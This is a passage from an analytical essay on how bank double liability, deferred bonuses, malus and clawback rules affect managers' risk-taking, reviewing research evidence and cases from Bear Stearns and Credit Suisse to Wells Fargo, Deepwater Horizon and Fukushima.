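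The two most careful comparisons concern the Depression. *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) compares banks in New York, where state banks had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where they did not. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) matches banks of similar size in neighbouring states. It counts a bank as distressed if it closed permanently or temporarily, sold itself to another bank or had to issue shares to replace lost capital.

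| Study | Banks | Banks with limited liability, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Grossman | State totals, 1892–1930 | More failures in normal times, fewer in crises |
| Goodspeed | American banks before 1863 | More failures in the Panic of 1837, no clear difference in other years |
| Calomiris and Wilson | About 40 New York City banks, 1929–33 | Asset values varied less |
| Mitchener | Counties, 1929–33 | No clear difference in closures |
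| Anderson and colleagues | New York and New Jersey, 1925–32 | Similar cash and capital before the Depression, larger loss of deposits during it |
| Aldunate and colleagues | About 4,200 state banks in the Depression | Rate of distress 29 per cent higher |

Part of the conflict probably comes from comparing whole states or counties. A state whose farmers were in trouble in 1930 would have had many bank failures under any liability rule. States with many small banks would also tend to have more failures, because small banks failed more often than large ones. Aldunate and colleagues removed much of this problem by pairing states in the same Federal Reserve district with similar failure rates among national banks. Counts of closures can also mislead, because a rule that leads owners to close early can raise the number of closures while reducing the losses.

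For these reasons, the result from Aldunate and colleagues deserves more weight than the older state totals, but it isn't conclusive. Limited-liability banks were 20 per cent more likely to close for good but 69 per cent more likely to be bought by another bank. Buyers often rescued failing banks in the Depression, but a purchase is a less certain sign of trouble than a closure.

The result could also have little to do with the bankers' conduct. Anderson and colleagues found that limited-liability banks lost deposits faster than double-liability banks, by an extra 2.75 percentage points every six months. Double liability gave depositors less reason to panic, and a bank that avoids a run may survive bad loans that would otherwise have sunk it. Aldunate and colleagues instead took the withdrawals as a sign that limited-liability banks were in worse health, though their own figures for 1928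 show no difference in borrowing or cash between the two groups. They suggested that the extra risk lay in the loans, or that owners began to gamble after their first losses, but acknowledged that runs might have contributed.

Anderson and colleagues added that calm depositors watch their banks less closely, which could offset some of the caution that liability produces in owners. This is less of a problem for the New England study, because a banker's marriage date was harder for depositors to learn than state law, and because the study found differences in the loans themselves.

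### Managers and passive shareholders

Double liability covered a bank's shareholders whether or not they ran it, and at most banks the people who ran it owned shares. The president and cashier, equivalent to today's chief executive and finance chief, sat on the board, and federal law required every director of a national bank to own shares with a par value of at least $1,000. Iowa required each director of its larger state banks to hold 5 per cent of the shares, so a director of a bank with $100,000 of shares at par could owe $5,000 if it failed. Many directors held more than the minimum.

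Making passive shareholders liable can reduce risk only if they watch the managers and can restrain them. This became less realistic in the 1920s, when many people bought bank shares during the stock market boom or inherited them from relatives who had been connected with the bank. When banks failed in large numbers a few years later, these shareholders received bills for losses they had not caused, often when they were already short of money. Their resentment helped to end double liability.

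Extended liability was also repealed because weak banks badly needed new capital, and investors did not want to buy their shares if they might have to pay again. Another reason was that deposit insurance now protected depositors, so a bank gained little from its owners' promise to pay. Kane and Wilson argued in *The Demise of Double Liability as an Optimal Contract for Large-Bank Stockholders* that the theory of efficient contracts explains both why extended liability lasted so long and why banks abandoned it.

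Congress removed double liability from new national bank shares in 1933 and let banks end it for all their shares from July 1937. Many prominent banks did so on the first possible day, and by 1953 all but 25 of almost 5,000 national banks had opted out. Macey and Miller thought the change was a mistake. The complaint about passive shareholders was a good reason to release them from liability, but not the presidents, cashiers and directors whom Hill and Painter would now make liable again.

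Aldunate and colleagues suggest that their findings support deferred pay and clawback for bankers, because managers in the Depression usually held large stakes. This is plausible, but their comparison combines the effects of caution among managers, pressure from outside shareholders and calmer depositors. Only the New England study separates out the effect of managers' caution.

### Why the liability was collectable

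Conditions at the time helped creditors collect under these rules. A few people often held the shares, and most banks served one town or city. Depositors probably knew who the main owners were and roughly what they were worth. A banker with a house and a business nearby could not easily hide them, although he could now keep his wife's property from creditors.

Losses also appeared fairly quickly. The New England bankers made their loans in the late 1860s and 1870s, and the depression exposed many of the bad ones by 1878, when the same men were often still alive and in business. A bank's books listed each depositor and the amount owed, so the official in charge could calculate the shortfall and divide it among the shareholders. Nobody had to prove that a particular decision had caused the loss or that any shareholder was at fault.

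Even so, the assessments on national bank shareholders covered little more than a quarter of creditors' losses. The system worked worst in the 1930s, because the slump that ruined the banks also ruined many of the shareholders who were supposed to pay. Owners' wealth is therefore a better guarantee when one bank fails than when a disaster affects everyone. The statute also made shareholders responsible for a bank's "contracts, debts, and engagements", which describes what the bank owed its depositors and lenders much better than it describes harm to strangers.

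## Compulsory deferral and clawback in banks, and laboratory tests

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments told banks to hold back part of each bonus for several years, and to cut it if the conduct or profits behind it turned out to be bad. They did not return to making a failed bank's owners pay its debts. Researchers have since had time to look for changes in how banks behave. Britain, which made its senior bankers wait longer for their bonuses than most countries did, has decided that the wait was too long.

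### What the rules require

In 2009 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of central banks, finance ministries and regulators, issued standards on pay at large banks. It asked the banks to defer 40 to 60 per cent of the bonuses of senior executives and other important risk-takers for at least three years, and a larger share for the most senior. The FSB can't make law, so each country had to write its own rules based on the standards.

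European Union law now requires banks to defer at least 40 per cent of a risk-taker's bonus, or 60 per cent of a very large one, for at least four years, or at least five for senior managers at large banks. Banks must also set written criteria for using malus or clawback, which must cover staff who were responsible for significant losses to the bank and staff who fell short of the expected standards of fitness and propriety. These rules were still in place in December 2025, according to *The Prudential Regulation Authority shake up and the quest for talent* (2025), a commentary by the pay consultancy WTW.

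Britain went further. A parliamentary commission had recommended deferring a substantial part of bankers' pay for up to ten years, because bad loans and misconduct can take a long time to surface. In 2015 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's bank supervisor, introduced minimum deferral periods of seven years for senior managers, five for risk managers and three to five for other risk-takers. Britain also made bonuses subject to clawback for at least seven years after the award. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which also supervises banks, allowed the clawback period to be extended by up to three years for a senior manager if an investigation was still under way.

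The United States has two relevant provisions, both in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 956 required six federal agencies to write rules against bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks at financial institutions. The agencies proposed a joint rule in 2011 and a stricter one in 2016. The 2016 proposal would have required senior executives at the largest institutions to defer 60 per cent of their incentive pay for at least four years, with clawback for seven years after vesting. Four of the agencies proposed it again in 2024, but the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) did not join them.

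Section 954 did lead to a final rule, which the SEC adopted in 2022. Companies listed on American stock exchanges had to have a clawback policy that complied with it by December 2023. If a company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any incentive pay that executives received in the previous three years because of the wrong figures, whether or not the executives were at fault.

Suppose a chief executive's bonus is 2 per cent of profits, and the company reports profits of $100m. If it later corrects the figure to $80m, the bonus should have been $1.6m instead of $2m, so the company must recover $400,000. But if the company poisons a river and its accounts are accurate, it recovers nothing under this rule.

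| Rules | Minimum wait for deferred pay | What can trigger a cut or recovery | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSB standards | 3 years | Poor later results | International guideline since 2009 |
| European Union | 4 years, or 5 for senior managers at large banks | Conduct that caused the bank significant losses, or unfitness for the job | In force |
| Britain | 4 years | Misbehaviour, serious error or a serious failure of risk management | Shortened in October 2025 |
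| US, section 956 | 4 years for the largest institutions, as proposed | Fraud, or misconduct that seriously harmed the institution, as proposed | Proposed in 2011, 2016 and 2024 |
| US, section 954 | None | A correction to the company's accounts | Adopted in 2022 |

Most of these triggers concern harm to the firm. The British one is the broadest, because a serious failure of risk management can count even if someone other than the firm suffers the loss.

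### Why Britain shortened the wait

In November 2024 the two British regulators proposed cutting the deferral period for senior managers from seven years to five. After receiving twenty responses, they settled on four years for all risk-takers covered by the deferral rules. The new rules took effect on 16 October 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform*, they became compulsory on 1 January 2026 for banks whose performance year is the calendar year.

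One of the regulators' reasons was that most problems appear within four years. The PRA had examined how long large banks took to discover the bad results of their staff's decisions. Its statement of the final rules, *PS21/25* (2025), reported that 70 per cent came to light within four years but less than half within three. The PRA gave the same answer to a respondent who wanted a three-year wait.

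The figure is weaker than it looks. It comes from reports that banks filed between 2018 and 2022, and the PRA's consultation paper *CP16/24* (2024) calls the findings indicative rather than definitive. The reports omit problems that nobody had found by 2022. The percentage also gives every event equal weight regardless of size, so a trading breach found in a month counts as much as a scandal that took ten years to emerge. British banks, for example, faced fines and compensation claims between 2011 and 2017 for mis-selling payment protection insurance, a practice that had begun at least a decade earlier. An outside panel pointed out that the PRA's draft did not discuss the remaining 30 per cent of events.

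The regulators replied that they had other ways to deal with late discoveries. They expect banks to freeze a bonus while investigating the person who earned it. Banks can also cut that person's awards from other years or claw back money for five to seven years after the award. These tools help, but a bank can freeze an award only if it starts investigating before the award vests, and money already paid is harder to recover.

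Besides shortening the deferral period from seven years to four, the reform reduced the amount at stake. Under the old rules, a bank had to defer 60 per cent of a £1m bonus, and a highly paid senior manager received none of the deferred part until the third year. Now the bank has to defer only 40 per cent of the first £660,000 and 60 per cent of the rest, and can pay out a quarter of the deferred sum each year, starting in the first. The table shows how much of the bonus the bank could still cut before paying it, assuming equal instalments.

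| Years since the award, after that year's payment | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 | £360,000 | £0 |
| 5 | £240,000 | £0 |
| 6 | £120,000 | £0 |
| 7 | £0 | £0 |

If the bank discovers a problem three and a half years after the award, it can now cut £117,000 instead of £480,000. Over the whole period, the amount at risk multiplied by the time it stays at risk falls by 61 per cent.

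Banks may also apply the shorter wait to bonuses they had already awarded but not yet paid, although the consultation paper had said that the change would not be retrospective. Regulators and banks can thus shorten managers' stakes after they have taken a risk. A manager who took a risk in 2022, expecting part of that year's bonus to remain at stake until 2030, may receive it several years early.

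Another reason was competition for staff, as banks had complained that the seven-year wait made it hard to recruit from abroad and from other industries, including technology. In the announcement by the PRA (2025), chief executive Sam Woods said the change was an example of the regulator's commitment to British competitiveness and would not bring back the reckless pay of the years before 2008.

### Pay moved into salaries, and few senior managers lost any

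The regulators also argued that long deferral had partly defeated its own purpose. Staff who must wait for their bonuses may ask for a larger salary, which malus can't reduce. Hoffmann and colleagues had identified rising salaries in their model of compulsory deferral as a possible sign that a rule was too strict.

Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), in *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, looked for such effects in regulatory data on staff pay at six large British banks between 2014 and 2019. Their clearest result concerned a different rule, the European bonus cap, which limited bonuses to at most twice fixed pay. Total pay growth did not slow for the bankers most affected by the cap, but some of their pay shifted from bonuses to fixed pay.

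A shift of this kind reduces the manager's stake. Suppose a banker has a salary of £300,000 and a bonus of £900,000, and the bank defers 60 per cent of the bonus, or £540,000. To meet the cap without cutting total pay, the bank raises the salary to £400,000 and reduces the bonus to £800,000. The deferred part then falls to £480,000.

The evidence on deferral itself is less certain. Sakalauskaite and Harris found some evidence that it raised bankers' total pay, as one would expect if banks had to compensate them for waiting. The PRA added that more of that pay seemed to have become fixed. But the sample had only six banks, and the bonus cap was pushing up fixed pay at the same time. Britain removed the cap in 2023, so later data may help separate the two effects.

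Even when banks could cut bonuses, they seldom cut those of senior managers. The PRA found that in 80 per cent of the events that led a bank to apply malus to an employee, no senior manager's pay changed. Some of those managers may have done nothing wrong, since a trader can hide a position from a careful supervisor. But the PRA had already told banks not to limit cuts to the people directly to blame, and it found little evidence that they consistently followed this guidance.

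The PRA has now turned that expectation into a rule. Banks must consider cutting the pay of managers whom they could reasonably hold responsible because of their role or seniority. When respondents asked whether every bad outcome would require an inquiry into who was accountable, the PRA left the decision to each bank. The rule may make senior managers more likely to lose pay, but it still relies on boards to penalise their own colleagues.

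American regulators also made little use of their first clawback power. A 2002 law let the SEC recover bonuses from chief executives and chief financial officers after misconduct led a company to correct its accounts. The law professor Jesse Fried (2016) counted only 14 enforcement actions under it between 2002 and 2012. The number may be small because the threat worked, but it also means that few executives saw the threat carried out.

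Bankers can also escape deferral by changing jobs. A new employer often replaces the deferred awards that a banker loses on leaving, and British rules require large banks to keep the old conditions on the replacement. In 2025 the FCA joined the PRA in exempting about 150 small firms, because copying a large bank's conditions was too complicated for them. The FCA acknowledged that a banker who moved to a small firm might get the deferred money immediately, but thought this was unlikely to encourage much extra risk-taking.

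### Risk before and after the rules

*Regulation of Executive Compensation*, which appears to be an early version of a study that Kleymenova and Tuna published in 2021, examines whether British banks took less risk after Britain's post-crisis pay code required them to defer more pay. It compares British banks before and after the code with other British firms, and with banks of similar size in the European Union and the United States. The comparison with foreign banks should remove the effect of any general fall in bank risk as the crisis passed.

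British banks deferred more of their bonuses after the code took effect, and they lengthened the deferral period as it required. There was some evidence that their risk fell as they deferred more. But the deferred bonuses also became less sensitive to performance.

In the published version, Kleymenova and Tuna reported that the affected banks contributed less to systemic risk, the danger that many banks will get into trouble together, and that more of their chief executives left. If those who left were the most inclined to gamble, the code improved the mix of bankers. But they may equally have been the most capable, with the best offers elsewhere.

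The comparison with foreign banks has two weaknesses. The European Union introduced its own deferral rules in 2011, soon after Britain, so the European banks were without such rules for only a short time. British regulators were also making banks hold more capital in these years, which would have lowered risk even if bonuses had not changed.

*How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) studied a change in the opposite direction. It concluded that when other banking regulation is strict, stronger rewards for success may have little effect on a bank's tail risk but can still encourage managers to take more systematic risk, meaning risk that moves with the whole market. That would be awkward for regulators, who worry most about systematic risk. The paper also found that limits on incentive pay had helped banks by reducing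 competition for staff.

The consultancy WTW called the evidence that Europe's rules had clearly reduced risk "at best, mixed". WTW advises employers on pay, so it has its own reasons to favour flexible rules, but this seems a fair description of the studies.

There is more research on clawbacks at ordinary companies, many of which adopted them before the law required it. Erkens, Gan and Yurtoglu (2018), in *Not all clawbacks are the same*, analysed the wording of 4,464 voluntary clawback provisions from 2007 to 2013. They scored each provision on the kinds of pay and employees it covered, how far it obliged the company to act, how many years it reached back and which events triggered it. They then matched companies that adopted strong clawbacks with similar companies that adopted weak ones, and compared how each group changed.

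Companies with strong clawbacks had to correct their accounts less often afterwards and were less likely to replace their chief executives. Companies with weak clawbacks showed no significant improvement over similar companies that had none. A clause that only lets a board consider recovering a bonus seems to do very little.

Erkens and colleagues were cautious about crediting the strong clawbacks with the improvement. A chief executive who can lose money because of someone else's accounting error should want higher pay, yet pay fell under strong clawbacks. They took this as a sign that the clawbacks were usually part of wider reforms, such as better internal controls and a more active board, that made such errors less likely. This is plausible, but pay may also have fallen because the clawbacks stopped chiefs from exaggerating profits, which would have reduced their bonuses.

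These results concern honest accounting, which is only loosely connected with safety. Babenko and colleagues (2023) came closer to measuring risk, finding that share prices became less volatile after companies adopted clawbacks. But a steadier share price is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, and boards that choose a clawback may already be planning to take fewer risks.

Managers can also respond to an accounting trigger by raising profits in ways it does not cover. Chan and colleagues (2015) found that after companies adopted clawbacks, managers relied less on accounting choices to raise reported profits and more on business decisions, such as cutting research spending. A manager could likewise raise profits by postponing safety work, and the accounts would still be accurate. An experiment by Pyzoha (2015) suggests that financial executives may also resist correcting the accounts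 when a correction would cost them money.

### Bonuses in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can assign people to bonus schemes at random, so the groups don't systematically differ in how cautious they are to begin with. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues (2018), in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice*, ran such an experiment at the Bank of England. Some participants received a bonus in proportion to their investment gains, with no penalty for losses. For others, the bonus was capped or subject to malus. The proportional bonus encouraged risk-taking, while the cap and malus both reduced it. Some evidence also suggested that people under the cap put less effort into searching for good projects.

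The difference became much smaller when participants had to hit a target, either a fixed return or a result relative to other participants, to receive any bonus. *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices*, a later summary by Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, reports that the effect of the restrictions weakened or disappeared when the target was high.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a trader can choose between a certain gain of £60 and an even chance of gaining or losing £200, and receives 10 per cent of any gain as a bonus. If a loss costs the trader nothing, the gamble pays the trader £10 on average and the safe choice pays £6. If malus takes £10 from an earlier bonus after a loss, the gamble pays only £5 on average, so the trader takes the safe gain. But if the trader earns a bonus only when the gain exceeds £100, the safe choice pays nothing. The gamble still pays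 £5 on average, so the trader takes it despite the malus.

Harris, Tanaka and Soane tested competition more directly, with 253 participants. People took greater risks when their bonus depended on how well their investments did relative to their peers'. The cap and malus reduced risk-taking when bonuses didn't depend on this comparison, but their effect was significantly weaker when they did. A bank that defers bonuses but bases them on performance relative to peers may therefore lose much of the benefit of deferral.

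Participants took less risk, however, when they could receive a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. This gives some support to Dudley's idea that bankers should share the cost of their colleagues' failures. It doesn't test his hope that they would also report one another.

A possible loss doesn't always make people cautious. *An experimental study of the effects of negative, capped and deferred bonuses* gave 153 students a two-period investment task. The students took more risk under a scheme whose bonuses varied more widely and were sometimes negative. One explanation is that people already facing a loss will gamble to escape it, like the manager whose bonus bank has gone below zero. But the wider variation in bonuses may have encouraged the risk-taking instead.

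All of these experiments involve small sums and short waits. In *Changing risk-taking*, an experiment with 173 participants, one of the three bonus schemes adjusted pay for later outcomes, but the two-year period was hypothetical. Participants didn't have to live without the money or wonder whether investigators would find them. There were also no shareholders who could respond to malus by offering a larger salary, as the British regulators thought banks had done. The experiments show that malus can change a person's choices when the penalty is clear and imminent, which it rarely is for bankers.

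### Disasters that managers have never seen

Participants in these experiments could also expect to experience the loss fairly often. Research on how people learn about risk suggests that they respond differently to very rare losses.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) asked 100 students to choose between pairs of gambles. Half of them read a description of the odds. The others instead learned by pressing buttons that produced sample results, as many times as they liked, before making one real choice. In one problem, they could lose 3 points for certain or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who had learned from samples.

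Students in the second group typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in all. Someone who samples the risky option seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the large loss. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that such small samples explained most of the result, so the students had not necessarily ignored a danger they knew about. The distinction matters because a manager whose only problem is never having experienced a large loss might learn from another firm's disaster.

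A disaster with a 1 per cent chance each year is much harder to learn about. About 74 per cent of managers would never see one in a 30-year career, and each safe year might make them more confident. Even a large deferred bonus may then do little to deter them, because their decisions depend on how likely they think a disaster is.

Experiments could understate or overstate how well malus works. If participants learn from 50 rounds of play, around 61 per cent of them will never see an event with a 1 per cent chance of occurring in each round, and malus may seem useless against it. If the researcher tells them the odds, they may give the event too much weight, as people often do with small probabilities they read about, and malus may seem to work better than it would for a manager who judges from experience.

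Before-and-after studies of real banks have a similar difficulty. Suppose researchers follow 50 banks for five years after a new rule, and each bank has a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year without the rule. They would expect two or three disasters without it, and one or two if it halved that chance. But even if the rule had no effect, there would be a 29 per cent chance of seeing no more than one disaster. Researchers therefore use volatility and similar measures instead, so their results can't show directly whether deferral prevents catastrophes.

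One part of the British reform may help with this problem. The PRA now expects banks to consider cutting pay even when a failure has caused no loss, for example when staff break the bank's risk limits but the bank hedges the position in time. Such breaches are much more common than disasters, so managers would see the penalty used and could learn from it. The approach depends on someone knowing in advance which limits matter, which is easier for a trading position than for a danger nobody has met before.

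## What managers lost when firms failed or caused disasters

Company filings, court rulings and arbitrations record what managers lost in some well-known disasters, so they show whether managers lost what they were supposed to lose. They are a poor guide to how many disasters a pay design prevents, because they cover only the disasters that happened. If 100 firms adopt a design that cuts their failures from ten to five, someone who studies only failures will see five firms where the design didn't work and none of the five it saved.

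### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

In March 2008 JPMorgan bought the American investment bank Bear Stearns in an emergency sale, and in September another, Lehman Brothers, filed for bankruptcy. The shares that Bear's chief executive still held at the sale had been worth $963m at the peak prices of early 2007, and he received $61m for them. The Lehman chief's shares had been worth $931m at the peak and became worthless. Some commentators concluded that pay could not have encouraged these men to take too much risk, since they had lost so much themselves.

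Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2009), in *The Wages of Failure*, added up what the top five executives at each bank had taken out before it collapsed. The figures are in millions of January 2009 dollars and exclude salaries.

| 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | 1,106 | 850 |
| Shares left after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
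| Total received | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Gain over the period | 664 | 413 |

Neither bank's pay arrangements required executives to repay bonuses when the profits behind them disappeared. Even if the executives had repaid every cash bonus from all nine years, the Bear team would still have been $337m ahead and the Lehman team $249m.

Most of the money came from selling shares, even though both banks generally made executives wait five years before selling awarded shares. (Lehman also granted options that executives could use sooner if the share price rose far enough.) The wait did little to restrain long-serving executives, because each year they could sell the awards from five years earlier. Both teams took money out every year from 2000 to 2008. A fixed waiting period puts only the last few years' awards at risk, however long an executive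 has run the firm.

Bebchuk and colleagues concluded that the executives had a reason to pursue short-term results even if that led to a later collapse, but did not conclude that they had acted on it. The executives could have sold more shares in 2007 and didn't, so they evidently did not expect the collapse.

The gain over nine years is also the wrong figure for judging deterrence. Money executives have already taken out is safe whatever they decide next, so only their remaining stake can influence the decision. In January 2007 Bear's chief still held nearly $1bn of the bank's shares, a far larger stake than most deferral rules would create, and the bank failed anyway.

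### Bonuses paid in bad assets

At the end of 2008 Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, assigned about $5bn of hard-to-sell assets to an internal fund, the Partner Asset Facility, and paid part of that year's senior staff bonuses in units of the fund. The assets included risky company loans and commercial mortgage debt, according to American Banker's *Credit Suisse Puts Shaky Debt in Exec Bonus Pool*, and the units went to the bank's two most senior ranks. eFinancialCareers (2008) reported that the employees' units would absorb any further losses on the assets before the bank's own capital did.

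The employees profited from the fund, which returned 70 per cent according to Euromoney. Meanwhile the bank's shares fell 26 per cent in 2010 and 41 per cent in 2011, according to a press account on the blog Witlines (2012).

One reason is that the employees received the assets only after the crash. Guerdon Associates' *Sub-prime bonus* notes that the assets had already fallen to about 65 per cent of their original value on average. Suppose a bank buys an asset for 100, passes it to employees at 65 and sees it recover to 80. The employees have gained 23 per cent, even though the asset is still worth 20 less than the bank paid.

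The plan couldn't have discouraged the original purchases either, since nobody knew about it when the bank made them. To discourage them, the bank would have had to promise in advance to pay people in whatever they bought, at the price they had paid. Credit Suisse used a second plan of this kind three years later, which also freed up capital for the bank, according to City A.M.'s *Credit Suisse bonuses paid in risk assets*. By then its bankers might have expected to share in their own bad investments, but a 70 per cent return would have given them little reason to be cautious.

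### Debt-like awards in the 2023 rescue

Credit Suisse later tried something closer to inside debt. From 2014 it paid part of senior bonuses as contingent capital awards, which imitated its additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds. These bonds pay interest like other debt, but are written off or converted into shares if the bank gets into serious trouble. According to Today in the Markets, the awards typically made up 10 to 15 per cent of a manager's bonus and vested after three years, and more than 5,000 people received them in 2021. UBS, a larger rival, had introduced similar awards for 2012. It would write them off if its capital fell below a set minimum or if the regulator judged it close to failure.

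In March 2023 customers lost confidence in Credit Suisse, and the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy it. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write its AT1 bonds down to zero. The bonds' terms provided for this in a "Viability Event", and FINMA (2023) argued that one occurred when the bank received emergency loans backed by a government guarantee. The employees' awards were also written down to zero. They had been worth 360 million Swiss francs at the end of 2022, according to finews.asia, which also reported that the bank had discussed with FINMA whether to spare them.

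These awards were riskier for managers than an unfunded pension, which ranks ahead of shares. At Credit Suisse, holders of contingent awards lost everything, while shareholders received UBS shares in exchange for theirs. If the gamble between 130 and 50 failed, a pension that ranked with the other debts would lose three eighths of its value, but one of these awards would lose all of it.

According to American Banker's *Credit Suisse staff face more deferred pay pain on Swiss ban*, the fall in Credit Suisse's share price also wiped out more than $600m of managers' deferred share pay and put special share awards of another 210 million francs out of reach.

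In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that the write-off of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds was unlawful. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) explains that the court found the bank had met its capital requirements in March 2023, so the event that the contract required for a write-off had not occurred. FINMA and UBS appealed to the Supreme Court, which suspended the ruling, so the bonds remain worthless for now, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, when SRF's *US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab* reported that an American appeals court had refused to let bondholders sue Switzerland in the United States.

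Former employees have taken the same argument to arbitrators in the United States, with mixed results. Bloomberg's *UBS Defeats Ex-Credit Suisse Managing Directors’ Back-Pay Claims* describes two claims, over pay awards of $360,000 and about $595,000. Both managers said the government loans had solved a shortage of cash rather than of capital. Their arbitrator rejected this, interpreting "capital adequacy" to include a bank's ability to keep operating under stress. A different arbitrator reached the opposite conclusion and awarded nearly $1m to a former head of currency trading. UBS is trying to overturn that award, saying it would otherwise have to disobey either the arbitrator or the Swiss government.

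### The government's own cut

The Swiss finance ministry also cut the bank's unpaid deferred bonuses. Executive board members lost all of theirs, managers one level below lost half and those two levels below lost a quarter. The cuts affected about 1,000 people. The government estimated that they came to 50 to 60 million francs for bonuses earned up to the end of 2022, plus part of the bonuses for 2023.

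Twelve managers, none of them from the executive board, challenged the order and won in 2025. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that their bonuses were contractual claims protected by the constitution (*No bonus reductions for former CS Managers*, 2025). It held that banking law allowed the government to hold bonuses back only while its support lasted, and that this support had ended by August 2023. The court also found that the ministry and UBS had not shown that any of the twelve had endangered the bank.

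The Supreme Court reversed this on 16 September 2026 in a final ruling. It held that the words about the duration of support limited when the government could give the order, not how long the cut could last. cash.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader* reports that the judges saw the cut as preventive rather than punitive, so the managers' personal fault didn't matter. The pay plans had also included a warning that staff might lose the money. The judges argued that merely delaying payment would still let bankers benefit from the state's help later, which they said "creates perverse incentives", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses*.

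Those affected lost only 68,000 francs on average, and the cash pay they kept for their last year of employment averaged about 1.4 million. Managers and other staff lost roughly one billion francs in total, counting the lost value of the deferred shares, the contingent awards and the ministry's cut. Blick's *Keller-Sutter durfte CS-Bankern die Boni streichen* puts the bonuses that the bank paid in its last ten years at 32 billion, so the losses equal about 3 per cent of that. The comparison is rough, because some of the 32 billion was probably paid in the same shares and awards. But it suggests that most of the money could not be taken back, even with a package that included shares, debt-like awards and a government power to cancel bonuses.

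### Boards that took pay back

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, harmed its customers without coming close to failure. Branch staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened perhaps two million accounts that customers hadn't authorised. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185m in penalties. Later that month, after senators publicly questioned the chief executive, John Stumpf, the independent directors cancelled about $41m of his unvested shares and about $19m of those held by Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches.

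The directors then commissioned an investigation. When they published its report in April 2017, they took back another $28m from Stumpf and cancelled about $47m of Tolstedt's options. They said all the executives involved had lost more than $180m of pay in total. In 2020 Stumpf also agreed to pay a bank regulator $17.5m and to leave banking for good.

These are large sums, and none of the money would have been at risk in an unfunded pension, because the bank could still pay its debts. But the board acted late. A newspaper had described the sales pressure in 2013, and the directors did not make cuts this large to the two executives' pay until the penalties had made the scandal national news. By then the executives had received several more years of pay.

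Former employees can also recover clawed-back pay in court. In 2021 Credit Suisse lost $5.5bn when Archegos, an investment firm to which it had lent heavily, collapsed. The bank fired at least nine senior executives, including Paul Galietto, who later challenged the clawback of his pay. Hoffman (2026), in *Credit Suisse trader fired for Archegos mess wins $8M in back pay*, reports that UBS, which had taken over Credit Suisse, had to return $8.7m to him.

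### Deaths, evacuations and a bill nobody could pay

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, Transocean's drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people, including nine Transocean employees, and caused an enormous oil spill. In its pay report to shareholders the next year, Transocean described 2010 as the best year for safety in its history, judged by its own measures. Safety made up a quarter of the formula for executives' annual bonuses, and they received about two thirds of the target amount for that part.

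One of Transocean's two measures was the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which counts a death the same as a cut that needs stitches. Suppose, using invented totals, that a company's staff work 40 million hours a year and suffer 180 injuries, a rate of 0.9. If an explosion kills 11 and injures 17 the next year but other injuries fall to 140, the rate drops to 0.84, which counts as an improvement. The other measure was meant to reflect how serious incidents could have been, but it did not stop the payment either.

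The board had not always relied on the formula. After four deaths in 2009, it withheld all executive bonuses for that year. For 2010 it allowed the safety payment, which came to a little over $250,000. The executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families, but only after a public outcry. Embarrassment can lead executives to give up pay that no contract puts at risk, though a firm can't count on it. *Former UBS executives return bonuses* describes another voluntary repayment, around the time of the Swiss government's rescue of UBS in 2008.

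The largest personal penalty on record followed the nuclear accident at Fukushima in March 2011. A tsunami disabled the cooling systems of a plant owned by TEPCO, the Tokyo power company, and the authorities evacuated well over 100,000 people. Shareholders sued the company's former directors on its behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen, or nearly $100bn, for costs that included compensation, decontamination and dismantling the reactors. The court found that they had ignored a credible warning, a 2008 estimate that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres at the site.

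The four were judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. With one billion yen each (again, an invented figure), they could together have paid 0.03 per cent of the judgment. The money would have gone to TEPCO, not directly to the people who had lost their homes.

In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the decision, finding that the warning had not been reliable enough to make the directors liable, and the shareholders appealed. More than 14 years after the accident, two courts had disagreed, on much the same evidence, about whether the directors should have foreseen it. A manager deciding whether to build a sea wall could reasonably have thought they were unlikely to have to pay anything.

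### Automatic triggers and human judgement

| Case | What was at stake | Trigger | Who decided | What managers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns and Lehman | Shares not yet sold | Fall in the share price | The market | Around $900m on paper for each chief |
| Credit Suisse, 2008 fund | Part of that year's bonus | Fall in the assets' value | The market | Nothing; they gained about 70% |
| Credit Suisse, contingent awards | Debt-like deferred pay | A "Viability Event" | The regulator | CHF 360m, with some claims still in dispute |
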